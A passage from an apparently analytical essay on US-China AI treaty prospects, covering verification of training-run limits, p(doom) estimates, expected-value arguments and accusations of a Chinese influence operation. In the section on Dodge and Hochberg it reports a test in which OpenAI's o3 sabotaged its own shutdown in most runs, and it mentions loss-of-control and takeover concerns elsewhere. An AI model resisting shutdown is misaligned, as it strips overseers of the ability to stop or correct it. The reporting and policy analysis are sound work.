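Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model that also accounts for how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser and how uncertain the technology is. They assume that a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, their formulas imply that both will race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each will pause whatever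 the other does. In between, each wants to pause but fears that the other will exploit it, a situation the researchers call "Trust".

The model also contains a world called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the state behind uses the chance to overtake it, as American critics expect China to do. Two of the researchers, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, so they were not looking for reasons to doubt that a moratorium could work, but they included this result. A bigger limitation is that somebody still wins in their model when both sides pause. Their "pause" is closer to careful development than to the open-ended prohibition that Tegmark and Zeng signed.

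*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It defines each state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses security, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper leaves catastrophe out of the formula because it considers defeat by a rival an immediate risk and misaligned AI a prospective one. The models differ mostly in what they assume leaders fear, and mathematics can't determine which assumption is right.

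### The case against an agreement

The Washington Post's editorial board published an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", Pekingnology reported. The board wrote that Zeng and Xue had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". Zeng has made that case elsewhere, but neither man made it on the panel. Xue counted the UN's work among the efforts that fell short, and Zeng mentioned the UN only to say that he had briefed the Security Council.

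Butler compared Sanders to Henry Wallace in *Bernie the Dupe*, published in The Wall Street Journal's opinion newsletter. Wallace, Franklin Roosevelt's vice president until 1945, ran for president in 1948 as an opponent of confrontation with the Soviet Union and hoped that friendly competition would gradually make the two systems more alike. Butler argued against trusting China because its government represses minorities, monitors its people closely and wants to replace the United States as the leading power. On the Cold War precedent, he wrote that the Soviets often broke their agreements and that only "credible American force" made them comply. Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reprinted most of this and added that Sanders had defended Mao's China in 1971.

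Wallace is a poor comparison for the panel. Nobody there expected China to become more like America, and Tegmark's argument assumed no trust between the two countries. Sanders held up Reagan as a model, and few conservatives would call Reagan a dupe. Butler's point about force is much stronger, and the history of Reagan's treaty partly supports it.

The Washington Examiner argued that international rules "tend to follow power, not precede it", so a country that gives up its lead in AI also gives up its influence over how others use it. This argument has some merit, because Beijing has little reason to accept limits proposed by a country with nothing to offer. But to get a mutual limit, Washington would at some point have to bargain with its lead by offering to slow down in return. The Examiner also insists that China would never reciprocate. If so, the lead might still let America win, but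 it could not bring about the agreement the panel wanted.

China Books Review takes a position between the two camps. It describes "a narrow window to shape norms" before China catches up, and recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". It is uncertain how long that window will last. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cites a Stanford study from April that put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart, although later tests of Kimi K3 found a wide gap. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, which favours negotiating early.

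In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest case against a treaty. Dodge studies arms control at a defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They predict that American courts would enforce a treaty while the Communist Party ignored it in China. China is behind in models and chips, so they think it wants everyone else to slow down while it speeds up. They also think AI is impossible to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory".

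The history they cite is also discouraging. After the First World War, the Allies knew that Germany was breaking the disarmament terms of the Versailles treaty but lacked the will to act. This is their best example because better inspection would not have helped. A treaty needs governments that will respond when they detect a violation, and a president under pressure to keep a summit friendly might ignore one.

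The claim that China would benefit from a slowdown is weaker. A halt that both sides kept would preserve America's lead, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse one. China gains only if it can cheat undetected, so this part of the argument depends on whether inspection can work. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote their section dismissing inspection, after a conversation with one of them, but its argument still deserves an answer.

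They would rather deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and talent, while America moves "as quickly as possible". They admit that current controls have gaps. Singapore has charged three men over servers with restricted chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. They also acknowledge the danger of losing control, but their plan does nothing to reduce it. They cite a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. In the two-state example, their advice is right if China will race whatever America does, but wrong if China would halt if America did and the danger exceeds 3.6%.

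Some opponents of a pause would accept other limits on AI. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* argues that a pause would protect the companies already in the lead, but accepts guardrails for the largest models and for autonomous systems with internet access. Two governments could agree on such rules without pausing AI development.

### The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed

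On December 8, 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Both kept their long-range missiles and those on ships and aircraft. They could also keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles they destroyed, so the treaty didn't directly reduce the number of warheads.

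Each country first declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors visited the declared sites to check the count, watched crews destroy the missiles and could return at short notice in later years. Each side also stationed a permanent team at the gates of a factory in the other country, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the American team could X-ray what left the plant.

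Sanders left out a part of this history that supports Butler's position. In 1983 the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985 and later accepted a ban on that whole class of missiles. Gorbachev had his own reasons to cut military spending, but Reagan had missiles to give up in exchange.

Critics are right that Moscow cheated on arms treaties, but it got away with the most where nobody could inspect. The Soviets ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of a convention that had no inspections. They also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile the treaty banned, and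 left the treaty in 2019.

### What inspectors could check in AI

The nearest equivalents to missiles are AI chips, the data centers that house them and the large training runs that need thousands of them at once. Inspectors can count chips and see data centers, but they can't tell from outside what the chips are computing, which is the main difference from a banned missile.

| What inspectors need to know | INF Treaty | A limit on large training runs |
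|---|---|---|
| How many there are | Each side declared its missiles and inspectors counted them | Inspectors could count declared chips, but smuggled ones would be missing |
| Whether production continues | Permanent teams watched two factories | Teams could watch the few factories that make advanced chips, in several countries |
| Whether a known site obeys the rules | Any banned missile was a violation | The same chips can do permitted or banned work |
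| Whether there are hidden sites | Mainly satellites and other intelligence | Satellites, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers |
| How to protect secrets | Each side could remove its warheads first | Inspectors must check a model without being able to copy it |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, addresses these problems for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A government would have to confirm that its rival's declared work follows the rules and that the rival has no large undeclared projects. The paper describes six fairly independent ways to do this. Three use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with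 staff and national intelligence agencies.

In outline, one technical method requires a developer to declare a training run and keep records of its code, its data and the state of the model at various points. Inspectors pick a stretch of the run, repeat it on a separate cluster of computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Power meters at the data center then show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did, since a hidden second training run would use extra electricity.

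This answers part of Dodge and Hochberg's objection. A model can switch from writing legal briefs to committing fraud without any visible change, but a treaty against superintelligence would limit how developers train models, and a large training run takes months and leaves traces. Verification isn't ready, but calling it impossible goes too far. Nobody has yet built the trusted clusters or suitable tamper-proof equipment, and a dishonest developer might design code and data to fool a partial check. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported one would face grave risk.

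Another difficulty is that governments could hide data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Six would use satellites to look for secret sites, and five would monitor power consumption. A determined government would try to avoid both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars deceiving inspectors. Some people have suggested that a state could put data centers under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale needed to train the most advanced models, and earlier research had not seriously examined how easily others could detect them.

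A harder problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the eight proposals do not assess whether their measures would still work as the necessary computing power shrinks and more actors become able to break an agreement. Inspectors who can look for a site with 50,000 chips would struggle to find every site with 500. A treaty might therefore have to lower its limits repeatedly and extend inspections to more and more ordinary computing. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and those risks would grow as the limits fell. They add that even if everybody obeys a limit on computing power, it may not prevent the danger that led to it.

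Inspection can help even when governments see little danger. In the two-state example, if a cheat who gets caught faces a rival that resumes racing on equal terms, and both governments put the danger at only 1%, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 59%. With no danger at all, the figure is 80%. Inspection can still deter cheating in that case because a mutual halt is worth slightly more than an even race. Nobody knows whether existing methods would reach either figure against a government trying hard to hide its cheating. The calculation also assumes that the other side responds, which the Allies failed to do after Versailles.

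### What would change minds

The disagreement depends partly on facts that governments could establish. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. American and Chinese engineers could each try to hide a training run on a test cluster while the other side's inspectors looked for it. Neither government would have to reveal its best models. If the inspectors usually found the hidden run, Dodge and Hochberg would have to give up the claim that nobody can inspect AI. If they usually missed it, Tegmark's hope of cooperation without trust would be much harder to defend.

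Critics who doubt China's intentions would need to see it make a real concession. Joining another UN group or signing a declaration concedes little, as would the loose understandings that the two governments reached later in 2026. Beijing would concede much more by declaring its largest data centers, letting foreign inspectors count the chips in them, or delaying a model that failed a shared safety test. The same standard applies to Washington, since Chinese officials have as much reason to suspect that America wants to slow China's AI development while continuing its own.

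The case for an agreement would be weaker if developers could train a frontier model on a small or scattered set of chips, or if either government were found to be hiding a large cluster during negotiations. It would also be weaker if researchers developed reliable ways to align and check advanced systems, because the danger would then be too small to justify a halt.

Leaders' beliefs are harder to observe. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been rising since 2023, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries and from 2023 and 2024. Dodge and Hochberg note that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Better evidence would be a change in what the two governments do in private, such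 as briefing their military planners on loss of control or funding inspection technology.

A frightening accident might change both governments' minds faster than any argument. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated fairly quickly on nuclear risks. The inspection equipment would still take time to develop, so governments that waited for such an accident could be ready to agree but unable to check that the other side had stopped.

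## Sanders's argument from a 10% chance of extinction

Sanders's argument for US talks with China requires the audience to accept less than any other argument for the panel's position. They need only believe that there is a 10% chance of extinction from AI and that talking might lower it. They can believe this even if they doubt that AI will escape human control and that China would keep an agreement.

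According to the Pekingnology transcript, Krueger said that even a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years would be "insane" and unlike anything people had encountered before. He concluded, "We absolutely need to stop it." Sanders does not seem to have made the argument with that number himself.

Sanders's statements that spring make the same argument without the 10% figure. On a press call around the time of the panel, he compared AI to a runaway train and said "we don't know where it ends up" (The Hill, partly reposted by prorevnews, 2026). In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, released on May 11 before the Trump-Xi summit, he recalled the arms control negotiations of the 1980s and wrote that AI's existential risk "demands nothing less". He may have used the figure in conversation, perhaps in Pod Save America's *Bernie vs. the Robots* (2026), a May 3 podcast in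 which he discussed the risk and the need for cooperation.

On the panel, Sanders quoted Hinton's figure of "10 to 20%" and asked whether it was an exaggeration. Elsewhere he has tended to describe the risk without numbers. In The Wall Street Journal, he reported Hinton's view as "a real chance". His Senate speech of June 22, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), was mostly about who should own AI, with one sentence on the danger that mentioned "potentially catastrophic consequences". On December 2 he said that the possibility of extinction was too serious to ignore even if the experts warning him turned out to be wrong, according to TMZ's *Bernie Sanders Warns A.I. Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026).

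### Where the numbers come from

People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The figures below for Musk, Amodei and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The time limit on Hinton's figure comes from Common Dreams.

| Person | Estimate | Of what | By when, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
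| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within three decades |
| Max Tegmark | "A lot higher than 20%" | The end of civilisation as we know it | If AI stays completely unregulated |
| David Krueger | Above 50% | Extinction or something equally bad | If nobody acts |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI killing all humans | Within ten years |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated |
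| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Tegmark and Krueger gave the odds if governments do nothing, so both could give a lower figure if governments regulated AI. Civilisation could also end without everybody dying.

The two estimates also cover different periods, so their percentages can't be compared directly. If the danger were the same every year, Hinton's 10% to 20% over three decades would come to about 3.5% to 7% per decade. Krueger's "even if" figure of 10% in ten years is therefore higher than the estimate Sanders had quoted, although it sounds like the bottom of Hinton's range. The danger probably isn't constant, since it depends on when someone builds superintelligence.

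Krueger told the panel that Hinton's personal estimate is more like 50%, "a coin flip", and that Hinton lowers it because other experts are less worried. This is reasonable, but if experts adjust their estimates towards one another's, the cluster between 10% and 20% is weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be.

Tegmark said he based his own figure on a paper he had recently published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He did not name it, but it was probably *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measures how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones in a few games. Such results can support concern about control, but they cannot establish a probability that civilisation will end.

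Hubinger's estimate attracted the most attention because he leads alignment science at Anthropic. He gave the figure in September 2026 while supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company with a public warning. According to Common Dreams, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Fortune (2026) reported that he added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

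In a post on September 3, *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) quoted the researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that an incident with OpenAI's agents felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra was describing how far the agents had got, not how likely a takeover is. Sanders also quoted Musk's view that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years. Musk's p(doom) is only about 20%, so unless he has changed his mind, he must think that people could lose control of AI and survive.

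### What surveys of researchers found

Krueger did not want his case to depend on a few famous names. He said multiple surveys show that most experts who publish in the top venues see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad.

The largest such survey supports him only in part. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. "Most" is barely true for one version of the question, and "a large minority, and perhaps half" would have been accurate.

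The answers varied with the wording of the question. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species. Their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. Because the median doubled when the question became narrower, neither figure is a precise measurement of the risk.

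About 15% of the invited researchers took part, and AI has advanced rapidly in the three years since they answered. A smaller survey in 2022 produced the same two medians, so Krueger was right that there is more than one such survey.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, which makes their low figures less reassuring but doesn't necessarily mean their extinction forecasts were poor.

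### From a probability to a policy

Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. If development continues as it is, there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction.
2. Extinction would be so bad that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal.
3. Cooperation between governments would reduce the probability by enough to outweigh its costs and any new dangers it creates.

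It follows that governments should cooperate. Krueger stated the first premise and clearly assumed the second, but went directly from these to the conclusion that AI should be stopped. The argument for cooperation depends most on the third premise, because a large risk is no reason to adopt a policy that leaves the risk unchanged.

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If a policy changes the probability of extinction from *p* to *q*, the expected number of lives it saves is 8.2 billion × (*p* − *q*). "Expected" means an average over many imagined repetitions of history, in each of which either everybody dies or nobody does.

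| Risk before | Risk after | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 82 million |
| 10% | 9.9% | 8.2 million |
| 10% | 9.99% | 820,000 |
| 10% | 10% | None |
| 10% | 11% | 82 million lost |

A policy's expected benefit depends on how much it lowers the risk. Lowering the risk from 50% to 49% saves as many expected lives as lowering it from 10% to 9%. Krueger and Hinton could therefore disagree widely about the odds of extinction and still value a treaty equally, and two people who both put the odds at 10% could disagree completely about whether a treaty would help. The starting risk mainly limits how much a policy can achieve. If the risk is 0.1%, even a perfect policy cannot save more than 8.2 million expected lives.

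The calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later, and many philosophers think losing them is the worst part of extinction. Including them would make every figure in the table larger, but would not make a useless policy useful.

### Why talks need less than a pause

The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose a programme of talks with China costs $100 million. If every life in the world has that $13 million value, the programme pays for itself by saving eight expected lives, which requires lowering the risk of extinction by about one in a billion.

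A pause would cost much more. Sanders told the panel that four AI companies would spend almost $700 billion on data centers in 2026. A pause that cost society the same amount would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 150,000 to be worthwhile, or 7,000 times as much. That is still tiny compared with 10%, so cost alone is a poor reason for anyone who accepts the first premise to oppose a pause.

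The more important difference is what happens if the policy goes wrong. Suppose that talks have only a 5% chance of producing an agreement, and that the agreement would lower the risk from 10% to 9%. The talks would save 4.1 million expected lives, even though they would very likely fail. Suppose instead that a pause has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by two, because a less careful developer takes the lead. On average, the pause would raise the risk by 0.2 percentage points, an expected loss of about 16 million lives, even though it is more likely to help than to harm.

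Talks can backfire too, if one side uses them to gain time or a vague declaration persuades the public that the problem is solved. But a government can leave talks at any time, while a long pause may be hard to undo because engineers and investors may have moved elsewhere. Talks can also show whether the other side would stop, and the best choice in the earlier two-state example depends on that.

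Sanders demanded more as the year went on. In May he wanted scientists to share technical information and agree on "AI redlines", dangerous behaviours that no AI system should show, and the two leaders to make progress towards a treaty. In September he called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. A 10% risk easily justifies the meetings between scientists, but to justify the pause, Sanders also needs evidence that it would work.

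### Guesses without a track record

Hinton admits that the first premise is weak. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN, as Axios reported. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. But nobody has seen a superintelligence, and extinction can happen only once, so nobody can ever properly score these forecasts. The range from Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the superforecasters' 0.38% shows how little the evidence constrains them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

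Some critics reject the panel entirely. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, devoted an episode to it the following week, and Bender called the video "a horrifying artifact". They have long argued that talk of extinction makes AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are and distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Companies do benefit from looking powerful, but that doesn't easily explain why an employee would say that his company has no concrete plan for controlling its future product.

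The best reply is that a guess may be too low as well as too high. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is acting as if the probability were zero, which is also a guess and a far more confident one. The argument also doesn't require a probability of exactly 10%. The expected loss is still 82 million lives at 1%, and 31 million at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

This reply supports the first premise but not the third. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 1% or 50%, nobody can tell whether a treaty would lower it from 10% to 9% or only to 9.9%, a difference of about 74 million expected lives. A senator can therefore use the calculations in this section to see which assumptions matter, but not to estimate a bill's benefit.

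### When a small chance could justify anything

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. However unlikely you think the promise is, the stranger can name a reward so large that, by this multiplication, you should hand over the wallet. Someone who reasons about AI this way could justify any law by saying that it might prevent extinction.

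Krueger's version mostly avoids the objection because 10% is not a small probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers wouldn't need a theory of tiny probabilities to decide to leave the plane. The comparison is less useful for deciding what to do next, because a passenger can avoid the risk by staying home, but people who refuse to build superintelligence are still at risk if someone else builds it.

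The December version of Sanders's argument is more vulnerable to objection. If a possibility is too serious to ignore even when the experts are wrong, then no evidence could make it safe to ignore, and the same would be true of any catastrophe someone can describe. His argument would be stronger if he said how likely the danger has to be before it deserves a response.

The third premise has the same problem. By the calculation above, talks are worthwhile if they lower the risk by one in a billion, but nobody could distinguish such talks from ones that raise it by the same amount. Advocates of a policy should be able to explain how it would reduce the danger. A summit declaration that AI should benefit humanity doesn't meet that standard, but a shared test for whether an agent obeys a command to stop does, because a failed test gives a developer a reason to delay a particular model.

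Sanders has another argument that avoids these calculations. He often says that a "handful" of rich people should not decide the future of humanity. On this view, even if the expected benefits are larger, the companies are wrong to impose a serious risk from superintelligence on people who, unlike airline passengers, never agreed to it. This argument still requires the danger to be real, but it doesn't need an exact probability, and it fits better with the rest of his politics.

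### The lives that waiting would cost

AI also saves lives, so delaying it could lead to some deaths. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders has launched a war against AI and robotics* lists benefits that a slowdown would put at risk, including faster discovery of cures and software that finds signs of disease that doctors miss.

By the same arithmetic, the more lives advanced AI would save, the more a delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a ten-year delay would mean 10 million lives lost, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.12 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, which total about 60 million a year, the same delay would mean 300 million lives lost and would have to lower the risk by about 3.7 points.

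Tegmark told the panel that AI could help cure cancer "and all the other diseases". His answer to the objection is that people can have these benefits without superintelligence, by building AI that is "narrow and controllable". If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would lead to few additional deaths. But it would lead to many if curing most diseases requires a system far more capable than human scientists. Sanders's data center moratorium is harder to defend on this point, because it would slow construction of data centers for medicine as well as those for superintelligence.

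### What a one-sided slowdown might do

At an Axios event in late March, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium approach "idiocy" and warned that it "simply means China's going to move quicker", The Hill reported in an article reposted by prorevnews. Republican Senator Jim Banks was more explicit about this fear, saying that if China wins the race, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us", according to his Senate office's *Sen. Banks on AI* (2026).

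Both senators can accept that extinction is possible and still reject a slowdown, because they fear it would lead to Chinese domination. Suppose an American pause lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the chance of Chinese domination by 30 points. The pause would be worthwhile only if domination were less than one-thirtieth as bad as extinction. Many people would say it is, since the victims of a dictatorship survive and may one day overthrow it. Others would disagree, especially if AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

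An agreement that binds both countries largely avoids this trade-off, so the objection is much stronger against a moratorium in one country than against the cooperation Sanders asked for at the panel. But the 10% figure makes the objection harder to answer, because someone who puts the danger at only 10% cannot say, as Tegmark does, that whoever wins the race will lose control. On that estimate, humanity survives the race nine times out of ten, and in many of those cases the winner may well control the most powerful technology ever built.

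## The accusations of a Chinese influence operation

Within three weeks of the panel, criticism of Sanders's guests had grown into a charge that the event was part of a Chinese influence operation, meaning an organised effort by a state or its proxies to sway another country's public debate, often covertly. The charge combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Chinese state media criticised American data centers.
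2. Accounts linked to China covertly posted similar criticism.
3. This changed American opinion.
4. Sanders's panel was part of the effort.

The first two are well documented. There is very little evidence for the third, and nobody has published anything that establishes the fourth.

### How the charge began

The Washington Free Beacon made an early version of the charge in the days before the panel, citing three Chinese examples. In October 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN released a video blaming "energy-hungry data centers" for higher energy prices in parts of the United States. In March 2026 China Daily ran an article headlined "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing", and in April Global Times complained about how much power data centers use. The Free Beacon also cited similar items from Russian and Iranian outlets, and wrote that the campaign "appears to have made inroads"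 with Sanders.

Nobody disputes that Chinese state media criticised American data centers, since these outlets published under their own names. But three items in about seven months is a small campaign, and all three were about energy, not extinction or loss of control. They repeated a complaint Americans were already making, and China Daily took its key quotation from an economist at Siena University in New York. The Free Beacon gave no indication that Sanders had seen any of this coverage, and two of the three items appeared after he called for a moratorium in December 2025.

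### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three channels

Sam Lyman expanded the charge into a full report on May 18, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Lyman is head of research at the institute, which promotes bitcoin. He had previously been a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the panel's first critics. He described three channels of foreign influence:

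| Alleged channel | Largest sum cited | Link to China | Link to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian state media | None for this coverage | Direct for the Chinese outlets | Direct |
| Groups funded by Neville Roy Singham | About $278 million to six US nonprofits, 2017–2023 | Disputed | Some of the groups campaign against them |
| Foundations of foreign billionaires | More than $2 billion to US advocacy groups | Very weak | Some recipients signed a letter demanding a moratorium |

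Lyman cited the same Chinese state media outlets and stories as the Free Beacon, as the news site Domino Theory noticed. His main addition was the argument that China pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers while its media warn Americans about theirs, and that "the asymmetry is what gives the operation away". The double standard is real, and it shows that China has a motive. But a rival's state media would probably report on high American electricity bills even if nobody in Beijing had a plan to stop data center construction.

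Singham is an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and sold his software consultancy, Thoughtworks, in 2017. The New York Times reported in 2023 that groups he funded worked together and closely followed Chinese government positions. These groups supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war organisation that his wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded. In January 2026 CodePink published an article opposing two Meta data centers, which it linked to "the new Cold War on China".

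That does not show that Beijing gives the network instructions. Lyman's strongest evidence on this point is a Delhi police charge sheet, from a case about an Indian news site in the same network, that names the Chinese government as the "ultimate paymaster". His conclusion describes the money as "judicially identified" as Chinese, but a charge sheet is a police accusation, not a court ruling.

The billionaires' channel has the largest sums and the weakest connection to China. Its main donors are Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and the Oak Foundation, which a British businessman started. The $2 billion covers many kinds of American advocacy. Lyman also cites a more relevant figure, $39 million in foreign donations to 12 groups opposing data centers. This is about 2% of the larger sum, and he does not show that the groups spent the money on that opposition. For the connection to China, he cites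 Oak's grants to environmental groups that try to reduce pollution from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas construction program.

Lyman then connects the money to Sanders's bill. On December 8, 2025, more than 230 organisations signed a letter from the environmental group Food and Water Watch calling for a national moratorium. One was Americans for Financial Reform, whose educational arm had received $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation in 2024. Sanders introduced his bill 107 days after the letter, and Lyman thinks such speed usually indicates coordination rather than spontaneous protest. The letter probably did influence the bill. The Free Beacon had already reported that Sanders was backing the group's proposal, and he called for a moratorium eight days after the letter. But advocacy groups write open letters to get politicians to adopt their demands, so this is evidence of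 ordinary lobbying by American organisations, some with European donors, and not of Chinese involvement.

### What Lyman wrote about the panel

Lyman opened his report with the panel, which he called "the culmination of an influence campaign across three documented streams of foreign input". His evidence was that Xue and Zeng had often appeared in Chinese state media. In a 2022 article for China Daily, Zeng used one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans. Xue told CGTN in February 2025 that American chip restrictions had driven Chinese companies to innovate. China Daily and Global Times featured Xue at least six times in 2024 and 2025.

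These appearances are further evidence that the two men are semi-official voices. Lyman also claims that they had spent years following Beijing's script on the debates that the moratorium addresses, but none of the appearances he describes was about American data centers.

Lyman also got an important date wrong. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, Xue gave the CGTN interview less than three months before the panel, then used Sanders's platform to repeat his case against export controls. The interview actually took place 14 months before the panel. Lyman quotes only two remarks by Xue from the panel, that the AI race is "an inaccurate narrative" and that the two countries should find "safe zones", and neither is about export controls. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's later summary of Lyman's work, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, omits the interval but repeats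 the claim that Xue argued against the controls at the panel.

The export ban in Sanders's bill counts against the theory. It would go beyond the existing American limits on chip sales to China, which Xue and Tricontinental, a think tank that Singham funds, both criticise. Lyman writes that "the convergence on a single policy outcome is already documented", but the bill and the Chinese position are opposed on export controls. A moratorium could still help China overall by slowing American companies.

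Lyman was more careful in his conclusion, leaving investigators to determine whether the three channels "formally coordinate". This is hard to reconcile with calling the panel a culmination, since separate groups acting for their own reasons have no joint campaign to culminate. Four days later, the Bitcoin Magazine Podcast was less cautious, claiming in its description of the episode *How China Hijacked Bernie & AOC's War on AI* (2026) that "the US Senate hosted" the panel and that two of the panelists "worked for the Chinese government". Sanders hosted it, not the Senate, and his Chinese guests advised the government but were not officials.

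### Cotton's letter

Republicans in Congress acted on the report quickly. On June 4, House members led by Brett Guthrie asked the FBI and two White House advisers for a briefing on foreign efforts to block data centers. On June 10, Senator Cotton (2026) of Arkansas asked Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche for a full investigation. He named Singham, repeated the $2 billion figure and said of Sanders's panel that "two of the four panelists were Chinese government affiliates". He added that Tsinghua, Xue's university, hosts several defence laboratories. Cotton did not accuse Sanders of a crime or claim to have evidence that China arranged the event.

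Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited only two sources in his letter, Lyman's report and the 2023 article in The New York Times. He wrote that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the network's ultimate source of funding, which presented an accusation by the Delhi police as an established finding. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had "disclosed" a covert Chinese campaign and noted his access to the most sensitive American intelligence, which makes the letter sound as if it drew on secret evidence.

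Later in June, the Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign* reported Lyman's findings and Cotton's request as new. Lyman had drawn on the same state media stories that the Free Beacon publicised in April. Readers might count the Free Beacon, the institute and the senator as three separate confirmations, but their state media evidence came largely from the same few items.

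### What OpenAI found

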